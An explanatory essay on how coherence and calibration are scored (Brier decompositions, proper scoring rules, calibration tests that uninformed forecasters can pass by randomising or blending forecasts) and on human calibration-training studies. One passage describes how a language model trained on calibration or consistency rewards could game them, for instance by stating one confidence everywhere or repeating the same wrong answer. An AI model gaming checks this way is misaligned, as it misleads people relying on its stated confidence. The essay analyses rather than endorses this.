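# How feedback on coherence and calibration can teach experts and AI models to pass checks without knowing more

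## What do coherence and calibration measure, and what do they miss?

Doctors, weather forecasters and intelligence analysts often have to say how likely something is, and many give a number. Psychologists and statisticians grade these numbers mainly by checking whether a person's answers fit together and by comparing the answers with what later happened. AI developers run similar checks on language models, the systems behind chatbots, and some use the results in training. Grades often rise after such feedback, but for different reasons. The person or model may have learned something about the world, may only be expressing old knowledge in numbers that fit it better, or may be giving answers that suit the check when nothing else has changed.

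In *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)*, Brown and Lindley (1978) describe a senior official at a government agency that was deciding which nuclear waste depositories to accept. The agency wanted a common scale for different harms to health, so analysts asked the official for his personal trade-offs. He equated one death with twenty cases of sterility, and one child born impaired with two deaths. Together, these answers imply that one child born impaired is as bad as forty cases of sterility. When the analysts asked him to compare the two directly, he equated one child born impaired with 1.1 cases of sterility.

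When the analysts pointed out the contradiction, it emerged that in the first comparison the official had been thinking about what lower fertility does to a whole society, including slower population growth, which made sterility seem fairly mild. In the direct comparison, he had been thinking about the anguish of a person who cannot have children. He then made sure to consider both in every comparison, which easily resolved the contradiction.

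His answers now agree, and he has probably considered more of what matters to him, but no later event can show that his new trade-offs are right. Brown and Lindley admit that decision theory does not settle how, "if at all", judgements forced into agreement are better, and that nobody can settle this without first defining "better". Probabilities are easier to judge because the events eventually either happen or don't.

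### Whether the answers fit together

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. For example, the chances of rain and of no rain must add up to 1. In *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978) asked a man for the probabilities that he would eventually die of cancer, heart disease, a stroke, some other natural cause or an unnatural one. Exactly one of the five must happen, yet his figures added up to 0.83. The simplest repair spreads the missing 0.17 evenly, adding 0.034 to each figure. Another repair, based on a different assumption about where his errors probably lay, adds 0.06 to cancer and only 0.01 to unnatural causes. They quote the statistician Leonard Savage, who wrote that "the theory gives no guidance for choosing" between such repairs, since both results are coherent.

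The even repair brings a small but certain gain. If the actual cause of death counts as 1 and the others as 0, the sum of the squared gaps between the five probabilities and the outcomes falls by about 0.006, whichever cause proves to be the real one. But the man knows no more about his heart or his lungs than before, and his ranking of the five causes is unchanged.

Reconciling a person's answers can achieve more when the answers draw on different thoughts. In another example from Lindley and colleagues, someone puts the chance of an energy crisis in the next decade at 0.7. The same person puts it at 0.5 if new solar technology arrives and 0.8 if it does not, and gives the technology a 0.5 chance of arriving, which implies 0.65. The paper's method combines the 0.7 and the 0.65 into 0.67. If the errors in the separate answers are unrelated, the combined figure is three times as precise as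 the first answer. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is only 1.5 times as precise, and some correlation is likely when one person considers the same factors each time. In either case, the method estimates the person's own underlying opinion more precisely but does not show whether that opinion is accurate.

Consistency, the wider notion, is agreement among related answers, choices or rankings, whether or not they are probabilities. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes a test in which 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure for 45 patients described on paper. Five of the patients appeared twice. A doctor's two estimates were within ten percentage points of each other in 62% of the repeats and more than twenty points apart in 13%. Large gaps are a bad sign, since the patient had not changed. They are stronger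 evidence than small gaps, because a doctor can give the same mistaken estimate twice.

### Whether the answers fit the facts

Accuracy, in the narrow sense, is the share of answers that are correct. Calibration is how well stated confidence matches results. When a well-calibrated person gives statements an 80% chance of being true, about 80% of them are. Lindley and colleagues regard calibration as using the probability scale properly. If it rains on only half the days for which a meteorologist gives a two-thirds chance of rain, the forecasts may still be informative, but users have to read this meteorologist's two-thirds as one-half.

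Overconfidence is average stated confidence minus the share of correct answers. This measure can hide errors that cancel out. Someone who states 100% confidence on half the questions and 60% on the other half, and gets 80% right in each half, has an overconfidence score of zero but is badly calibrated on both halves.

Discrimination, which forecasters also call resolution, is the ability to give higher probabilities to claims that turn out true than to claims that turn out false. (Mellers and colleagues use the word more loosely, for the habit of giving different answers to different cases, which one can measure without knowing the truth.) A person can have good calibration and no discrimination, or the reverse, so testing one does not test the other.

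### One score and its parts

The Brier score puts calibration and discrimination into a single number. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* writes it in this form, with *f* for the forecast, *o* for the outcome and *N* for the number of forecasts:

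Brier score = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

Lower scores are better. A score of zero means that the forecaster assigned 100% probability to the correct outcome every time, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The score is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) observed that forecasters may start "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the grade than to work out the weather. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to do so. Later writers call such a score a proper scoring rule, meaning that assessors get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

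A little algebra shows that the Brier score qualifies. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is *p* but reports *q*. The expected score is then

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The reported forecast has no effect on the first term, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*. By contrast, a score that uses the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes 80% and reports 80% can expect an average distance of 0.32, but reporting 100% lowers it to 0.20. A proper rule removes this incentive, but it rewards an honest report of a belief whether or not the belief is well founded.

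To see what lies behind a Brier score, sort the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. Let group *k* contain *nₖ* forecasts of *fₖ*, let *ōₖ* be the share of that group in which the event happened, and let *ō* be the share over all forecasts. The score then splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = ō(1 − ō) + (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − ōₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(ōₖ − ō)²

Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, explain the three terms. The first is the variability of the outcomes, which the forecaster can't control. It equals the score of someone who always states the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. The second is the calibration error. The third, discrimination, is subtracted, so more of it lowers the score. Because the first term is the same for everyone who forecasts the same events,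 two people who earn the same score on those events can't differ in a way that makes one better on both calibration and discrimination. Merkle and Hartman, like Brier in 1950, add up the squared errors over every possible outcome, so their figures for two-outcome events are twice as large as when only one outcome is scored.

*Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) illustrates the difference with two imaginary doctors who estimate the sex of newborns, an idea taken from Varda Liberman and Amos Tversky. Suppose that half the babies are boys and Doctor A gives a 50% chance of a boy every time. The forecast matches the share of boys, so the calibration error is zero. But every baby gets the same forecast, so discrimination is also zero, and the score is the full 0.25.

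Doctor B always says either 0% or 100%, and is right 80% of the time in each case. When B says 100%, 80% of the babies are boys, and when B says 0%, 20% are, so the squared gap is 0.2², or 0.04, in both groups. Both rates are 30 percentage points from the base rate of 50%, so discrimination is 0.3², or 0.09. B's score is therefore 0.25 + 0.04 − 0.09 = 0.20, which is better than A's even though B is much worse calibrated.

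If B sees this record and starts saying 80% instead of 100% and 20% instead of 0%, the calibration error disappears and the score falls to 0.16. But B still sorts the babies into the same two groups and is still wrong about one in five.

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows how to read these terms as differences between the scores of three forecasts. B's original forecasts score 0.20, the recalibrated ones score 0.16, and always forecasting the base rate scores 0.25. The calibration error is the 0.04 difference between the first two scores, which B lost through poor reporting. Discrimination is the 0.09 by which B's knowledge, when reported well, improves on the base-rate forecast.

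Research on AI models often uses two other measures. To compute expected calibration error, researchers group forecasts or answers by stated confidence and average the absolute gap between confidence and results across the groups, giving larger groups more weight. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly drawn true case received a higher probability than a randomly drawn false one, with ties counting as half.

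| | Doctor A | Doctor B at first | Doctor B after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of a boy | 50% | 0% or 100% | 20% or 80% |
| Share correct | 50% (guessing) | 80% | 80% |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

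These figures depend on how the question is asked. Suppose B names the sex and then states a confidence in that answer, as researchers often ask both people and models to do. After the change, B says "boy, 80% sure" or "girl, 80% sure" every time. The confidence figures no longer separate right answers from wrong ones, so measured discrimination drops to zero although B knows as much as ever. Stone and Opel warn about this. The Brier score is still 0.16, but B's knowledge now shows up in the variability term, which depends on the share of correct answers. Anyone testing for new knowledge therefore has to look at accuracy as well as discrimination.

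### What a better result can mean

Suppose Doctor B learns to read ultrasound scans, is then right 90% of the time, and reports 10% or 90% depending on the scan. Discrimination rises to 0.16 and the score falls to 0.09. B has gained new knowledge, meaning that accuracy or discrimination has improved on questions the feedback did not cover. B could also improve accuracy and discrimination by memorising the sex of babies already born, so a fair test needs babies B has never heard about.

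B's earlier move from 100% to 80% improved B's reporting. The stated confidence fits B's existing knowledge more closely, while accuracy and discrimination are unchanged. B did learn something about B's own record, but it may not apply to other cases. On a harder set, where B is right only 60% of the time, 80% would again be too high.

Brier's 1950 paper gives a real example of forecasts that needed such a correction. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, it rained 7% of the time when the forecasters gave a probability below 20%, and only half the time when they gave 80% or more. They could tell wet periods from dry ones fairly well, but their high probabilities were much too large, and Brier concluded that they should adjust their scale.

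Better reporting is useful even though it adds no knowledge, because other people act on the number. For example, a surgeon may be right to operate only if the chance of a disease is above 90%. If a diagnostician with Doctor B's old habits says 100%, the surgeon operates, and one patient in five does not have the disease. If the diagnostician says 80%, the surgeon orders another test first. A surgeon with the diagnostician's full record could correct the 100% to 80% alone, but few people who receive a forecast have such a record. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) treats the benefit to decision-makers as a separate kind of goodness from the forecast's match with events and its match with what the forecaster believes.

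Doctor B could instead have responded to the news of being overconfident by saying 50% for every baby. Calibration error would fall from 0.04 to zero and overconfidence from 0.20 to zero, the same result on a calibration check as moving to 80%. But the Brier score would worsen from 0.20 to 0.25, and anyone relying on B would no longer benefit from what B knew. This is cosmetic improvement, meaning a better result on a check without new knowledge or better reporting. As Doctor A shows, someone who knows nothing about the case can pass a calibration check.

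Discrimination scores can also rise without any gain in skill. Stone and Opel note that using more distinct probabilities is enough to raise them. In the extreme case, a forecaster gives each of ten babies a slightly different probability of being a boy, 51%, 52% and so on. Each group of equal forecasts then holds one baby, so the share of boys in it is either 0 or 1, and measured discrimination reaches its maximum. This does not improve the total Brier score, because the calibration error rises to match.

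Gaming a check means doing better on it by some means other than improving at what it was meant to measure. The term includes unintended effects. Doctor B might settle on 50% out of honest caution, and the forecaster with ten different numbers might just be trying to be precise.

### How feedback and training act on the score

The effect of feedback on people depends largely on what it contains. Stone and Opel distinguish performance feedback, which describes how someone's judgements have done overall, from environmental feedback, which is information about the thing to be judged. Telling a doctor "you are overconfident" is performance feedback, while "a high fever goes with pneumonia" is environmental feedback. A third kind, outcome feedback, shows whether a particular judgement was right. Of the three, only environmental feedback gives the doctor a direct way to sort the next patients.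 In Stone and Opel's experiment, feedback on calibration reduced overconfidence without improving discrimination.

The feedback a model receives in training is a number, called the loss, rather than a comment it could think over. A program computes the loss from the model's outputs, and an optimisation procedure makes many small changes to the model's internal settings to reduce it. If the loss is the Brier score, it can fall because the model separates true from false more sharply or because it tones down excessive confidence, and the total score doesn't show which happened.

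Developers can also use narrower rewards, for calibration or consistency. A calibration reward depends on how well a model's stated confidence fits the correctness of its answer. If it measures only calibration, a model that is right 60% of the time can get the top score by stating 60% confidence in every answer. Consistency training rewards a model for giving consistent answers across related questions, wordings or samples. Its simplest form doesn't check whether the answers are correct, so a model that gives the same wrong answer to every wording of a question gets the full reward.

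## Can someone who knows nothing pass a coherence or calibration test?

A coherence test compares a person's answers only with one another, so passing it requires no knowledge of the world. In a comment on Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Joseph Kadane describes a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered one. These beliefs are coherent, though Kadane would expect the weather to contradict them before long. A calibration test is harder because it also compares the answers with what happens. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can still pass it, and sometimes does better than one who knows a lot and gives forecasts that reflect it.

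### The guaranteed gain from repairing a contradiction

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set gets a better Brier score however events turn out. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) explains that he used the absence of any such better-scoring rival as one of two definitions of coherence. The other is that nobody can combine bets at a person's own odds so that the person is certain to lose. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) extend the result on scores to every continuous proper scoring rule. They also prove the converse, that no rival can match or beat a coherent forecast in every outcome.

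Suppose someone gives event A a probability of 0.6 and also gives 0.6 to A not happening. Exactly one of the two statements will turn out true, so the squared errors are 0.4² and 0.6², which add up to 0.52 whether or not A happens. The table compares this with three coherent forecasts.

| P(A) and P(not A) | Coherent? | Summed score if A happens | Summed score if A does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
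| 0.6 and 0.6 | No | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | Yes | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 1 and 0 | Yes | 0 | 2 |

Geometry explains the gain in the second row. Each pair of probabilities is a point in a square. The summed score is the squared distance from that point to one of two corners, (1, 0) if A happens and (0, 1) if it doesn't. The coherent pairs lie on the straight line between these corners. Moving from (0.6, 0.6) to the nearest point on the line, (0.5, 0.5), brings the forecast closer to both corners. By Pythagoras's theorem, the score improves by the squared distance moved, which is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

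Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, state the general rule that moving to the nearest coherent forecast improves the score by at least the measured incoherence in every outcome. The man whose probabilities for five causes of death added up to 0.83 made his small, certain gain this way, by adding 0.034 to each probability. The nearest forecast depends on the scoring rule, however. Under a logarithmic score, he would instead multiply the odds of each cause by the same factor.

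In the example, a coherent repair is guaranteed to improve the score only if the new P(A) lies between about 0.49 and 0.51. Keeping 0.6 for "not A" and lowering A to 0.4 is just as coherent, but it improves the score only if A turns out to be false. That repair suits someone with good reason to think A unlikely. If the chance of A is 40%, its expected score is 0.48, which beats 0.50. But the contradiction between the original forecasts is not a reason to think A unlikely. Anyone can get the guaranteed 0.02 improvement without knowing anything about A, by changing both forecasts to 50%, the forecast of someone with no idea. A coherent forecaster who is certain of A, as in the last row, risks a far worse score than the incoherent one.

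### Coherent forecasters must expect to be calibrated

Suppose a forecaster states the chance of rain each day, sees what happens and carries on indefinitely. Suppose also that all the forecaster's beliefs fit a single probability distribution, including beliefs about how to respond to any future run of weather. Dawid proves that this forecaster must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. Given everything known so far, the forecaster expects each day's error to be zero on average, so the errors should cancel over many days. The same holds for any selection of days, such as all Mondays or all days after rain, as long as someone selects each day before seeing its weather.

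This certainty is not evidence about the weather, since Kadane's odd-and-even forecaster would share it. Dawid saw it as a problem for the theory of coherence. Suppose a forecaster each day names a temperature that they think the next day's maximum is equally likely to be above or below. If the maximum is above the named temperature on 80% of days for years, common sense suggests naming higher temperatures. But a coherent forecaster has to treat each day as a separate fair coin flip and the whole record as an unlikely coincidence, so correcting the forecasts would be incoherent. Dawid recommended correcting them anyway, and treating one's own beliefs like a statistical model that one replaces when its record is bad. Kadane was less troubled, because no finite run of days contradicts a claim about the infinite long run, and because nobody could spell out beliefs about every possible future.

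The conflict would vanish if some coherent forecaster were certain to be calibrated whatever the weather did. Dawid doubted that such a "self-calibrating" distribution could exist, and Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that it cannot. For any fixed rule that turns the past into a forecast, it could rain exactly when the rule gives less than a 50% chance of rain. Every forecast would then be wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

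Real weather does not respond to forecasts this way, and a novice can do well on ordinary sequences. Dawid describes a forecaster who starts with no information and, after *r* wet days out of *n*, puts the chance of rain at (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If the share of wet days settles, the forecasts settle on the same number, and the novice ends up calibrated. A closer check might still reveal the forecaster's errors. For example, if wet days tend to follow wet days, the forecasts will be too low on days after rain.

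### How randomising guarantees calibration

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) shows how a forecaster can get around Oakes's problem. It treats forecasting as a game against Nature, an imaginary opponent who picks the sequence of outcomes. Nature can always make a fixed forecasting rule miscalibrated. But a forecaster who is allowed to choose between forecasts at random can bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies, on any sequence.

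Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a particularly simple procedure:

1. Choose a scale of permitted forecasts, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%.
2. For each number on the scale, keep a running gap. This is the number of rainy days that followed that forecast, minus the number there should have been. If it rained on seven of the ten days with a 40% forecast, the gap at 40% is +3.
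3. If any number has a gap of zero, forecast that number.
4. Otherwise, find two neighbouring numbers of which the lower has a positive gap and the higher a negative one. There is always such a pair, because the gap cannot be negative at 0% or positive at 100%.
5. Choose between the two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their gaps.

Suppose the gap is +3 at 40% and −1 at 50%. The forecaster then says 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4. Rain would widen the gap at 40% and narrow the one at 50%, and a dry day would do the reverse. Foster and Hart track the sum of the squared gaps. Each day, it changes by roughly twice the chosen forecast's gap times the outcome minus the forecast. Here, the expected change is 0.15 whether or not it rains. This is small because the two forecasts are only ten points apart, and a finer scale would make it smaller.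 Over many days, the gaps grow too slowly to leave more than a small calibration error.

The procedure uses no information about clouds, seasons or air pressure. Foster and Hart call it "backcasting", because each forecast balances the errors of earlier ones. Foster and Vohra's first algorithm, found in 1991, was harder to analyse but worked in much the same way. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) describes an almost identical version, which also chooses at random between two neighbouring numbers, so the randomness hides only the last digit of the forecast.

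The guarantee holds only if the outcome does not depend on the random choice. As *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) points out, someone who controls the event and hears the forecast first can always prevent calibration by making the event happen only when the forecast is below 50%. The guarantee can also take a long time to become useful. In *Calibrated Forecasts*, Hart (2022) proves that *N*³ periods are enough to bring the calibration error down to 1/*N*. A thousand forecasts are therefore enough for an error of ten percentage points, and a million for an error of one point, though a forecaster may need far fewer when the outcomes are less adversarial.

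Hart's proof also helps to explain why such a strategy exists. If the forecaster knew how Nature was choosing the weather, they could be calibrated by stating the true probabilities, so they have a good reply to each of Nature's strategies. John von Neumann's minimax theorem for two-player games then implies that a single randomised strategy works against all of them.

### Stricter tests

The minimax argument uses little that is specific to calibration, so theorists soon applied similar reasoning to other tests. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) credits Ehud Lehrer, and also Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Rakesh Vohra, with extending the result to a broader class of calibration-like tests. In Lehrer's 2001 paper, each inspector compares forecasts with outcomes on days of their own choosing, such as the days after rain that would have exposed Dawid's novice. An ignorant forecaster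 can satisfy almost all of the inspectors. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra (2003) also let the inspectors sort days by the forecast. Their theorem covers any list of checks, even an infinite one, as long as the checks can be numbered and each one selects its days in advance.

In another 2003 paper, Sandroni no longer assumed that the test measures calibration. The test only has to end after a fixed number of days and be fair to real experts. If anyone who states the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are, then an ignorant forecaster who randomises also has at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever happens.

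Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni removed the time limit in 2008. Their result assumes that the test rarely rejects the truth and that any rejection depends only on the forecasts made up to that point. It no longer holds if the test can also use what the forecaster would have said after events that have not happened. They built such a test in *A nonmanipulable test* (2009). It requires an expert to provide a complete theory at the start, with probabilities for every possible future history, which a weather forecaster who gives only tomorrow's chance of rain does not do.

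### Proper scores and rival experts

A simpler reply to these theorems is to use a proper score instead of a calibration test. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, and the other, like Doctor A, says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. No procedure, randomised or not, can guarantee a score below 0.25 on every sequence, because nobody can expect to do better than that when the outcomes are fair coin flips.

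It is hard to set a pass mark for a Brier score. An expert who correctly gives a 50% chance of heads on every fair coin flip scores 0.25, while a novice in a desert where it rains on 2% of days can get a better score, about 0.02, by saying 2% every day. A Brier score is therefore much more informative when someone else has forecast the same events.

In 2008, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proposed a test that compares two experts directly, which *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) identifies as a test based on the likelihood ratio. The tester multiplies together the probabilities each expert gave to what actually happened, then divides one expert's product by the other's. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance to the outcome they consider likelier on each of ten days and is right on eight, while another always says 50%. The ratio is about 6.9 to 1 in favour of the first. If one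 expert states the true probabilities, a rival who cannot see the future has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever getting ahead by twenty to one, whatever their strategy. The ratio may not separate the two if the rival's forecasts stay close to the true probabilities, but then the rival is also forecasting well. If neither expert is informed, the test may simply favour the luckier one.

Also in 2008, Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed a cross-calibration test, which groups days by the combination of everyone's forecasts and checks each forecaster's calibration within each group. In the place where it rains every other day, it always rains when the first forecaster says 100% and the second says 50%, so the second fails. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* reports that an expert who states the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others do. When such an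 expert takes part, an ignorant one can pass only if the true process belongs to a set that is "small" in a topological sense, though not necessarily improbable.

Dawid (1985) showed in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* that any two sequences of forecasts that meet a demanding criterion of calibration must agree in the long run. If they kept differing, an inspector could pick out the days when one forecast was clearly higher than the other, and the share of those days with rain could not match both. More recently, *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with contracts whose payments depend on the outcome. The aim is for informed forecasters to accept the contracts and uninformed ones to refuse them.

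### When honest forecasts get worse calibration scores

A calibration test also lets people who do know something hold back part of their knowledge. Suppose an expert knows that the chance of rain is 90% on half the days and 30% on the rest. The expert would pass by saying 60% every day, but fail by saying 100% on the wetter days and 20% on the others. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) proves more generally that, for processes whose statistical behaviour is stable over time, an expert can pass by blending true probabilities together but not by making forecasts more extreme than the truth.

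Many calibration measures even give the blended forecasts a better score than the honest ones. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) calls a measure truthful if forecasters minimise their expected penalty, at least approximately, by stating the probabilities they believe. It shows how measures can fail this test using outcomes in blocks of three: a fair coin flip, then a certain 0, then a certain 1. An honest forecaster who knows this pattern says 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 blocks, the number of ones among the coin flips will typically miss 50 by about four, so the honest forecaster has a small calibration error by chance.

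A less honest forecaster can avoid even that. After a coin flip of 1, this forecaster says 50% for the certain 0, and after a coin flip of 0, says 50% for the certain 1. Each block then has one success and one failure among its 50% forecasts, so the calibration error is exactly zero. But hiding a known outcome in every block doubles the Brier score, from 0.083 for the honest forecaster to 0.167.

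Haghtalab and colleagues found large incentives of this kind in every existing calibration measure they examined, except proper scores. Proper scores fail another of their requirements, that good forecasts of chance events should have a penalty close to zero. Their own measure grades only a randomly chosen subset of the days, so a forecaster cannot tell which past errors need cancelling. An honest forecaster's expected penalty under this measure is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest that any strategy could achieve. Measures based on how much users lose by acting on the forecasts can have a similar flaw. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) shows that one of them can reward a forecaster who is certain of an event for forecasting 75% instead of 100%.

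These examples rely on learning each result before making the next forecast. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that the problem remains when someone grades a whole batch at once. Suppose the true probabilities are spread between 1/3 and 2/3, with no two the same. If the forecaster states them exactly, each forecast is its own group, as with the ten babies, and the expected calibration error is at least 1/3. A forecaster who says 50% every time has an error close to zero in a large sample. Hartline and colleagues proved that, for all the calibration measures they knew of, replacing each forecast in a set with the set's average never worsens the score, whatever the outcomes.

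They then built a measure without this flaw. It cuts the probability scale in two, adds up the differences between forecast and outcome on each side, squares the two totals, and adds the squares. The score is the average of this sum over all possible cuts, divided by the square of the number of forecasts. Its expected value combines the forecaster's own bias, which is zero for honest reports, with the chance variation in the outcomes, which no report can change. A forecaster therefore no longer gains by putting all the forecasts in one group.

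The new calibration measure, like any usable one, still approaches zero for every calibrated forecaster as the sample grows, including one who always states the base rate. It no longer penalises informative forecasts, though it barely rewards them.

The flaw matters even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, compared versions of an image classifier trained on different amounts of data. With a standard calibration error, the trend between calibration and predictive quality reversed when they sorted the same predictions into 5 groups instead of 2,000. With their truthful measures, the trend stayed the same. Someone using the standard error to pick the best version could therefore have chosen a different one depending on the number of groups.

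*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that when forecasts are made one after another, no measure can be exactly truthful and also reliably separate calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters in long sequences. This is because a rare run of bad luck can make dishonesty pay off. Suppose a forecaster says 50% for each of ten fair coin flips and all ten come up 0, which happens once in 1,024 tries. If the next ten outcomes are certain to be 1, the forecaster can keep saying 50% and turn a terrible calibration record into a perfect one. But such opportunities are so rare that Gokul and colleagues could design measures under which the possible gain from dishonesty shrinks almost exponentially as the number of forecasts grows. One of their methods ignores small calibration errors that chance could explain and adds a small fraction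 of the Brier score.

### What this means for real experts

The theorems show what a forecaster could do, but they are not evidence that real experts do it. Foster and Hart stress that they do not accuse well-calibrated forecasters of consciously balancing their errors. They argue that calibration is so easy to achieve that finding it should not surprise anyone. They suggest checking whether forecasters' new errors tend to offset their old ones, which would be a sign of such balancing.

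Many tests of experts don't provide enough feedback for this method to work. In a quiz about the height of the Eiffel Tower or the freezing point of mercury, people usually learn the answers only at the end, so they can't track the gaps between their confidence and their accuracy and correct for them as they go. They can still pass as Doctor A does, by guessing on true-or-false questions and always stating 50% confidence. A doctor or an intelligence analyst may learn a few dozen outcomes a year, often late, far fewer than the thousand that Hart's guarantee needs for an error of ten points.

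The theorems also don't imply that well-calibrated experts know nothing. Foster and Hart cite the news site FiveThirtyEight, which gave events about a 10% chance in 107,962 forecasts, and 9% of those events happened. Skilled forecasters could produce that record, but so could someone who gave the same number to likely and unlikely events. To help tell these cases apart, one could compare the site's Brier score with a rival's, or with the score from always forecasting the base rate, on the same events.

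## What do people learn from feedback on their calibration?

Psychologists have tried to improve people's calibration by pausing a long quiz at intervals to show them how their stated confidence compares with how often they were right. In one of the most intensive attempts, *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), subjects completed 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions. For each question, they chose between two answers and stated how likely they were to be right. After each session, the researchers gave each person a set of scores and a graph of stated confidence against the share of correct answers, and discussed the results with them for five to ten minutes.

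Calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement followed the first round of feedback. The remaining ten sessions, with 2,000 more judgements, added little. A second experiment with only three training sessions showed the same pattern. About a third of the subjects already used probabilities quite well on some tasks before any training. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. According to Stone and Opel's review, discrimination (the ability to give higher probabilities to things that turn out to be true) did not change.

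People usually learn history or geography one fact at a time. When nearly all of the gain in calibration comes after one look at a graph, this suggests that people learned a single thing, such as that they are too sure of themselves.

Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, tested calibration feedback and discrimination feedback separately. Their subjects forecast the results of 55 football games in each of four sessions and received feedback before each of the last three. Calibration feedback improved calibration and reduced the tendency to set probabilities too high. Again the change came in one step, this time between the second and third sessions. Giving people only the results of the games had very little effect, and discrimination feedback, which contained nothing about the teams, did little more.

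The feedback also led people to switch from two-digit probabilities such as 0.73 to one-digit ones such as 0.7, and those who received calibration or discrimination feedback used fewer different numbers overall. Using fewer numbers can by itself improve a calibration score. Even if a forecaster states the true probabilities, chance produces a calibration error of about 0.06 when 55 forecasts are spread over 20 different numbers between 0 and 1, but only about 0.03 when they are spread over ten. Part of the measured gain may therefore have come from rounding. But rounding up and down does not lower forecasts on average, so it is unlikely to explain why people stopped setting their probabilities too high.

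### Calibration feedback and an art history lecture

These studies used different tasks for different kinds of feedback, which makes them hard to compare. Stone and Opel therefore tried two kinds of feedback on the same task, with 84 students who knew little about art history. The students saw 100 slides, mostly of paintings and sculptures, and gave the probability that each work came from the later of two named periods. Half of the slides were hard and half were easy, based on an earlier group that got about 60% of the hard ones and 80% of the easy ones right. The three students with the best overall accuracy would each win $20.

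A 45-minute training period followed. One group of 29 students received calibration feedback. An experimenter spent a few minutes with each student, explaining the student's own calibration graph and giving advice, especially to avoid unjustified answers of 0% and 100%. Another 30 students heard a half-hour lecture on the features of each art period and practised on 20 slides from the first test. The remaining 25 did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides, so better discrimination on this second test would be evidence of new knowledge.

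The table shows the averages before and after training. Average confidence is the share of correct answers plus overconfidence.

| Training and slides | Correct answers | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback, hard | 56% → 58% | 75% → 69% | 0.188 → 0.106 | 0.048 → 0.039 |
| Calibration feedback, easy | 73% → 75% | 77% → 72% | 0.042 → −0.022 | 0.106 → 0.116 |
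| Lecture, hard | 57% → 71% | 75% → 90% | 0.176 → 0.184 | 0.054 → 0.092 |
| Lecture, easy | 74% → 81% | 78% → 92% | 0.041 → 0.112 | 0.109 → 0.141 |
| No training, hard | 58% → 60% | 77% → 77% | 0.188 → 0.168 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| No training, easy | 75% → 79% | 80% → 82% | 0.049 → 0.023 | 0.112 → 0.135 |

On the hard slides, calibration feedback cut overconfidence by almost half. This was a larger fall than in the untrained group, though the difference was only just statistically significant. Discrimination fell slightly, but chance could easily explain the drop. The lecture, by contrast, greatly improved discrimination and the share of correct answers but left the students as overconfident as before. On the easy slides, discrimination also rose in the untrained group, and the lecture group's gain was not significantly larger.

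The students who received calibration feedback reduced their overconfidence mainly by avoiding the ends of the scale. In the other two groups, 0% and 100% were the most common answers, and on the hard slides they were also among the worst calibrated. The students with calibration feedback rarely gave these answers and mostly chose probabilities between 30% and 70%. But on the calibration graphs, their probabilities were only slightly closer to perfect calibration than the same probabilities from other students.

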